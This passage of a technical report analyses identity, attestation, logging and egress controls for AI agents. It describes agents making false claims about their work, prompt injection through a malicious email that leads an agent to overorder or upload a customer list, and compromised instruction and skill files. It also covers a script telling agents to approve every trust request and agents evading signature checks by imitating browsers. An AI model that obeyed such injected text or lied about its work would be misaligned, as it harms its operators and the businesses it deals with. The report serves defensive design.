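| AP2, SCITT and HTTP signatures together | All three sets of checks | 365 (51.3%) |
| PCM | Records from parties other than the agent | 10 (1.4%) |

Sender signatures expose few lies because a dishonest sender can sign false statements with its own key. The payment protocols detect most false claims of permission, but they provide no evidence about tests, hosts or files. Adding SCITT helps against forged records, but it does not require a genuine record to support the claim it accompanies.

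These figures reflect a missing function more than a flaw, since most of the six protocols were never meant to check whether a test suite passed. Ghosh modeled the protocols from their specifications without running their software, and added the models after seeing PCM's results. PCM also had an advantage because its own developer wrote the benchmark. In the first round it accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then fixed the specification, added messages to test the fixes, and ran the benchmark again. PCM might accept lies more often if they were of a kind Ghosh didn't think of.

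All ten lies that PCM accepted relied on stale evidence. In five, the tests had passed but failed after the code changed. In the other five, something had overwritten the file after the recorded write. PCM rejected 626 lies and marked 76 as unproven, so a receiver that acts on unproven claims loses part of the protection. Ghosh had set four targets in advance, and PCM missed two of them. One was to accept no lies, and the other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had proper evidence. PCM proved 76 of 78. It did not prove the other two, which were claims about reaching a host, because the server had answered "404 not found".

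A proven claim shows that something happened, but not that the claim is still true or that the event mattered. For example, a test suite can pass because it tests nothing. A misled agent can still make any request that its permissions allow. The largest assumption is that whoever runs the signer is honest. If the wholesaler runs it, PCM protects B when someone hijacks A, but not when the wholesaler dishonestly records an approval that Alice never gave.

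### Attesting the running software

Attestation is meant to show which software is using the key. As a program loads into a protected area of the processor, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. The hardware then signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer or cloud provider vouches for. B's software compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expects. Channel binding can tie the attestation to the current connection.

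How much attestation proves depends on what the hardware measures. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to show that a particular guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, ran before the agent replied. The hardware measures the guardrail and the software around it. The developer's agent loads afterwards and is not measured, so that its instructions can stay private, and the model runs on another company's servers.

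The system detected every simulated attack: ten changes to the guardrail's code, 100 corrupted attestations and 100 altered replies. It added 25% to 38% to processing times and needed a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour. However, one of the guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content in the tests, and B would receive an equally valid attestation whether the guardrail caught a problem or missed it. The guardrail's code must also be public, so a dishonest developer can search for ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the attestation as proof of safety.

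Other designs measure more of the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check, just before the agent runs, that its model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions match the approved versions. The check has only been simulated so far. It doesn't measure the machine the agent runs on or recheck other agents that the request reaches later. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) puts a hash of the agent's result into the signed statement about the machine, so that pairing the result with a different machine's statement can be detected. Its test used an emulated chip and a stand-in for the model's measurement, so it demonstrates the method but not the security of real hardware. For models that run on someone else's servers, Otsuka and colleagues describe SVIP, which is meant to show that a specific model produced a specific output.

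Even a complete measurement would describe the agent only as it was before it started work. If A reads a malicious email, the hashes of its model and instructions stay the same, but A may now order ninety pallets when its job allows forty. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting the agent's observed actions instead, by checking them against limits derived from its authorised job. This could catch the order for ninety pallets, but not an order for forty to the wrong warehouse if the limits don't cover the address.

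### Identities tied to hardware chips

A registry can make Sybil attacks more expensive by requiring a separate physical device for each identity. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry that accepts security chips, smart cards and similar devices whose manufacturers certify a unique built-in key. The agent proves that it has access to the device, and the registry stores a hash of the device's public key and refuses to register a second identity for the same device. At an assumed price of €30 per device, a thousand identities would cost €30,000, while a thousand ordinary keys would cost almost nothing. Agents without such hardware can still join, at a lower level of trust.

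The registry checks the device, not the agent, so after enrolment the operator can change the model, the instructions or all the software on the machine, or plug a smart card into a different computer. Drake's draft also accepts virtual security chips, which cloud providers implement in software, so an extra identity may cost no more than renting another virtual machine.

The shared registry isn't running yet either. Until it is, companies issue identities under their own domain names, and each enforces the limit only among its own identities. One device could therefore back identities at several companies unless someone compares their records. The draft expired on 24 November 2026.

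### Deriving a model's weights from its key

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) ties the key to the model itself. The agent is a small neural network whose 416 weights are all computed from its private key with HKDF. At registration, it publishes a hash of the weights and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the private key, that the weights and the public key both come from it. At each later step, the agent proves that it ran the network with weights matching the hash, and signs the result. A program on a test version of the Solana blockchain rejects steps run with any other weights.

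This agent ran for 2.36 days without a rejected step, and the program rejected a step when Suzuki substituted different weights. Unlike the attestation systems, this design doesn't rely on trusted hardware.

The design works because the network is never trained, so its weights can be effectively random numbers derived from a key. A useful model's weights come from training data, so they can't also be derived from a key. An operator could publish a hash of a trained model's weights, which would reveal a later replacement. But anyone with the same model could register the same hash under another key, so the weights would no longer identify one agent. Proving every step of a model with billions of weights would also take far more computation.

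The binding doesn't distinguish between copies of an agent, because a copy with the same key has the same weights. In Suzuki's control test, two agents with the same key behaved identically. Suzuki's agent also keeps its key unencrypted on one machine, so a thief who copies the key gets the agent's full authority. Malicious input can also steer the agent without invalidating any proof.

### The accountability argument

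Supporters of agent identity can accept these limits and still argue that signatures are useful. Drake calls the proposed registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". It would establish which identity acted, while others would handle reputation, monitoring and access control. If B receives several bogus orders signed with one key, the freight company can block that key, warn other carriers and show the orders to whoever is responsible for the key. The company could do little of this reliably if the orders were unsigned or came from ten agents that shared a password.

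The argument is strongest between companies that have a contract. The contract can make the wholesaler liable for every order signed with A's key, whichever program, copy or model produced it. The freight company then doesn't need to find out whether an email misled A. The wholesaler chose the model and its permissions, so it can better prevent the next mistake, and liability gives it a reason to buy a keystore or require approval for large orders. In Ramil and colleagues' framework, each agent similarly acts under a time-limited delegation from a responsible person.

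The argument is weaker between strangers, since an operator whose key gets blocked can make another. Drake's answer is to make identities permanent as well as scarce, so that a bad reputation stays with the identity. But Drake's registry also admits agents with no responsible human operator. Such an agent may lose future business because of a bad reputation, but the freight company still has no one to bill for the wasted truck.

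A signature identifies only the key, so the wholesaler needs other records to find out what went wrong. Pilot's registry log records which node acted, but the entry would be the same whether A or the spreadsheet add-on had used the socket. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype keeps ordinary logs, which an intruder might edit. PCM's log is better suited to an investigation because the agent can't change it and it shows which results came from someone other than the agent.

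Attribution and revocation come after the first harmful act. A freight company can absorb the cost of one unnecessary trip, but it may not be able to recover a payment or a deleted database. For actions that are hard to reverse, a strict limit on what the key may authorise does more good than a reliable record of who used it.

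## Traffic that never passes through the overlay

A limit on what a key may authorise works only where something checks the key. An agent on an ordinary machine can connect to almost any server on the internet without signing anything or involving Pilot's daemon.

### Two orders from one machine

Suppose A places two orders with the freight company. It sends one over Pilot to B, which is private and shares no smaller Pilot network with A. It places the other through a public booking form at `https://www.freight.example/book`, using curl, a command-line program for web requests. curl opens a plain socket, an ordinary TCP or UDP connection that the operating system provides to any program.

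| Step | Order over Pilot | Order through a plain socket |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the order | A gives it to the daemon, with B's virtual address | curl gives it to the operating system |
| Finding the destination | The registry gives out B's internet address only if A and B are a trust pair | DNS, the internet's directory of names, gives the website's address to anyone |
| Opening the connection | The daemons run the signed handshake, and each checks the other's key | curl checks the website's certificate, and A presents no key |
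| Sending the order | Each packet carries A's node ID, which the encryption authenticates | Each packet carries the internet address of A's machine or office router |
| Record in Pilot | The registry's log shows when A and B became a trust pair | None |

No Pilot check applies to the web order because the daemon never receives it. The daemon has its own UDP socket and doesn't handle other programs' connections. Some VPN software changes the machine's routes so that all outgoing packets pass through it, but Teodor's draft describes no such change.

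Even the order sent over Pilot leaves only a partial record. Teodor lists the events that the registry logs, including registrations, trust pairs, network membership and key changes. The list does not include individual messages, so the log shows that A and B approved each other in May but not that A ordered forty pallets on Thursday. An operator can have the daemon report events to a web address, which may give a fuller record, but only of overlay traffic.

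Suppose the freight company revokes the trust pair. Even if that closes the overlay path at once, A can still use the booking form, because the web server never checks the registry. The freight company has to block A on the website separately, and it may not know which visitor is A.

Connections outside the overlay are a bigger problem for the wholesaler. If a malicious email gets A to upload the customer list to E's website, there is no trust pair to check or revoke, and Pilot's log has no record of the upload.

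Pilot's own software also uses plain sockets. According to Teodor's README from July 2026, the software sends a signed event to a telemetry server when someone browses or installs apps from Pilot's app store, unless the operator opts out. Its automatic updates also bypass the overlay.

### Instructions to prefer Pilot

Pilot's daemon writes instructions into the configuration files of Claude Code, Cursor, OpenClaw and other agent programs, telling the agent to try Pilot's tools before web search or curl. Pilot Protocol's *skillinject*, the project page for the component that writes them, says the instructions are there because agents come with those other tools and would otherwise keep using them out of habit. It compares the change to making a third-party browser the default on a computer.

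The same page describes the injected text as "a strong nudge, never a command", and the text leaves each decision to the agent. According to a copy of one of Pilot Protocol's injected files, Pilot's structured replies are faster and more reliable than scraping public sources. Teodor's skill file on ClawHub, which distributes such instruction files for OpenClaw, instructs agents not to use Pilot for standard HTTP requests to the public internet, so an agent that follows it exactly will send its ordinary web traffic through plain sockets.

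An instruction in the configuration file only adds text to the model's input, so it cannot block a connection. The model combines it with the user's request and whatever else the agent has read, including any prompt injection, and then picks a tool. If it picks curl, the operating system opens the connection without checking the file. Programs that the agent starts, such as a package installer, can also open connections without a model reading the instruction. By contrast, the operating system enforces file permissions and firewall rules whichever tool the model picks.

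The instructions create a separate risk because the daemon downloads them from a public GitHub repository. Teodor acknowledges that if someone compromises the repository, "injected content could influence your agent's behavior". According to Pilot Protocol's package documentation, *skillinject* (2026), the daemon fetched the instructions every 15 minutes by default in May 2026. By July, the default for new installations was to fetch them once and then only when the operator requested an update. That slows an attack on existing installations, but a new installation would still download whatever the repository contains that day.

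According to the May documentation, the daemon also downloads helper scripts from the same repository and marks them as executable, so whoever controls the repository could probably put programs on the machine as well as text. In some coding agents, a text file alone may be enough to run commands. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious skills supply chain risks in coding agents with dynamic context* describes skill files with embedded commands, the first of which can run before the model processes anything.

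Pilot's project page describes an optional signature check on the downloaded files. If enabled, it would stop an intruder who controls the repository but lacks the signing key. The daemon's sandbox option would not help much with a hijacked agent, because it confines the daemon's own file access to one directory and does not restrict network connections.

One automated review of version 2.0.0 of Teodor's skill file on ClawHub reported a script that told agents to approve every trust request and run every task they received. All 64 security vendors that VirusTotal consulted found the skill clean. Both results may be right, because antivirus products mostly look for known malicious code, and the reported problem is a set of instructions. A person would need to read the file to check the report. If it is accurate, an agent that followed the script would form a trust pair with anyone who asked.

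### Identity at the gateway

In Teodor's demonstration of Pilot's gateway for ordinary programs, curl opens a test agent's website at a local address, 10.4.0.1. The overlay carries that request, but a browser on the same machine that opens `www.freight.example` still connects directly over the internet.

B can't tell which local program sent the request, and curl has only a local address for B. The daemon has checked B's key, but curl depends on the gateway's table to map 10.4.0.1 to B. If the operator assigns that address to a different agent, curl will connect to the new agent without a warning, and the signed handshake will succeed because that agent's key is genuine too.

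A's identity can also go unrecorded when B enters A's order into the freight company's scheduling database. The database has its own login for B, so its log lists B as the source of every booking B makes. Unless B copies A's node ID into the record, or A signed the order itself, nobody reading the database later can tell which customer placed the order.

### Controlling connections at the source

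*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models reached real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Before a test, an operator can try to reach an outside server from the same environment and call off the test if the attempt succeeds.

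Egress control means rules, enforced outside the agent, that limit which outbound connections its machine can make. The most common form is a default-deny firewall, which blocks every connection except those on a list. It covers curl, the spreadsheet add-on and any other program on the machine. The main drawback is upkeep, because each new supplier or data source needs a rule.

The firewall also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Teodor's gateway demonstration uses sudo, which runs a command with administrator rights. An agent with unrestricted sudo could switch off a firewall on its own machine, so a firewall elsewhere on the network is safer.

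Simple firewall rules match internet addresses, and many websites share an address. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web is behind the network of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites. If the freight company's site and E's site both use Cloudflare, a rule that allows one may also allow the other. A permitted service can also pass data on. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email can email the customer list to anyone.

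In an isolated network environment, the agent's machine has no route to the internet or can reach only a few internal services. This suits tests, and jobs whose data the operator can copy in beforehand, but an agent that compares live freight prices could not work there. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), an automated review, rated a Pilot skill file "suspicious" with medium confidence and recommends running the daemon in a container or virtual machine and limiting its network privileges. Operators need to do both because container software usually allows outgoing connections by default.

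An identity-checking proxy makes web requests for agent A, whose machine can reach only the proxy. A connects with mutual TLS. The proxy checks A's key, looks up which websites A may use, records the request and forwards it. A plain socket provides none of these checks or records. The proxy can also hold the passwords for outside services and add them to A's requests, so A has no password to leak.

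To check more than the website's name, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so the operator has to install the proxy's certificate authority on A's machine. Decryption breaks channel binding and programs that accept only one particular certificate, and it makes the proxy a valuable target. Like any check of a key, the proxy's check doesn't show which program used the key or why.

### Websites that check signatures

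Websites can also control agent traffic by checking signatures and refusing unsigned requests. The main scheme for agents that have no account with the website is Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major's current draft of it expires on 5 March 2027.

Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a February 2026 survey of 30 agents, found only one that did, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Six of the 30 identified themselves much as the Chrome browser does and used home or local internet addresses, so their requests looked like a person's.

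More companies have started signing their traffic since then. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore signs its browser traffic and that Google signs some of its agent's requests. Google calls its signing experimental and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome who says Meta began signing around 12 October. The researcher saw signatures from Meta's personal agent Muse and one of Meta's crawlers, but only on a "relatively small number" of requests, and gave no percentage.

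There seems to be no published figure for how many websites check signatures, or how many refuse unsigned requests. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, describe a Cloudflare scan of the 200,000 most visited domains. Of the sites left after filtering, 78% had a robots.txt file, the long-standing way to tell crawlers what they may visit. Two newer standards for agents together appeared on fewer than 15 sites.

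The scan also looked for published Web Bot Auth keys, but Jesus and Morrison give no number. A count wouldn't have shown how many sites check signatures, because a site needs to publish keys only if its own bots sign requests. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026), a software vendor's assessment from August, describes the scheme as in production at several organisations but "still niche on the open web".

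Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, so many sites can probably use the results without writing any code. But it also verifies bots without signatures if they publish a list of their IP addresses and keep a stable name, or if they pass a reverse DNS check. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) describes a roughly sevenfold rise in yearly submissions to register bots, but a registered bot doesn't have to sign.

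Most public websites can't refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs either. An agent that imitates Chrome can therefore avoid the scheme by not signing, which is why *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, calls voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth ineffective against agents that don't identify themselves. To detect these agents, sites have to use fingerprinting, guessing from technical details and behaviour whether a visitor is an agent. The DataDome researcher thinks fingerprinting is still necessary for Meta's traffic.

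Honest agents also have a reason not to sign, because a website can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. Cloudflare lets site owners set separate rules for search crawlers, agents acting for a user and crawlers that collect training data. Since 15 September 2026, its default for new domains has been to block user agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements, according to Itdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots*. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) describes self-declaration as a liability for agents until they can prove what they are.

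Proof of identity would help in only some cases. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, gives three reasons for blocking: security, mistaking an agent for a scraper, and a deliberate choice by the site. A signature can correct the mistake, but a publisher that doesn't want agents will still block them.

Unlike a public website, the freight company's agent-only booking service can refuse every unsigned request without turning away human visitors, though it would lose customers whose agents can't sign. The company would also have to limit how long signatures last. Web Bot Auth recommends that they expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for replays. The scheme has no way to revoke keys. An operator can remove a stolen key from its published list, but each website will accept the key until it refreshes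 its copy of the list.

None of this helps the wholesaler if A uploads the customer list to E's website, because the checks happen at the destination and E has no reason to refuse the upload.

### The case for an overlay

An overlay that carries only part of the traffic can still protect a service that accepts connections only through it. If the freight company takes down its booking form and lets B receive orders only over Pilot, A can no longer use curl to get around a revoked trust pair. B's machine can stay behind an office router, with no public web server for strangers to attack. The freight company also doesn't have to rely on the wholesaler to configure a firewall.

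Mutual TLS would provide a similar key check, and two companies with fixed servers and a contract may not need more. Pilot adds a way to find and reach agents on machines without public addresses, plus the approval step. Teodor also compares Pilot with a central platform that carries every message, whose owner can see all the traffic and whose failure cuts everyone off. Pilot's registry is central too, but it does not carry the messages.

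The wholesaler gets less protection, because a trust pair doesn't restrict where A sends data. If A can give the daemon commands, a malicious email can get A to request a trust pair with E. Once E's side approves, A can send the customer list through an authenticated tunnel.

Egress control can force the wholesaler's agent to use the overlay. Suppose the firewall allows connections only to A's model provider, Pilot's registry and Pilot's relay. The daemon's direct attempts to reach B fail, so it switches to the relay, and the order arrives. A can't open the booking form or E's website. The relay adds some delay, and all of A's orders depend on it.

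The firewall can't inspect traffic inside the tunnel, so A could send data to any agent that approves it, including one that forwards the data to the ordinary internet. The wholesaler therefore has to block A from using the trust-handshake commands and let an employee choose A's trust pairs.
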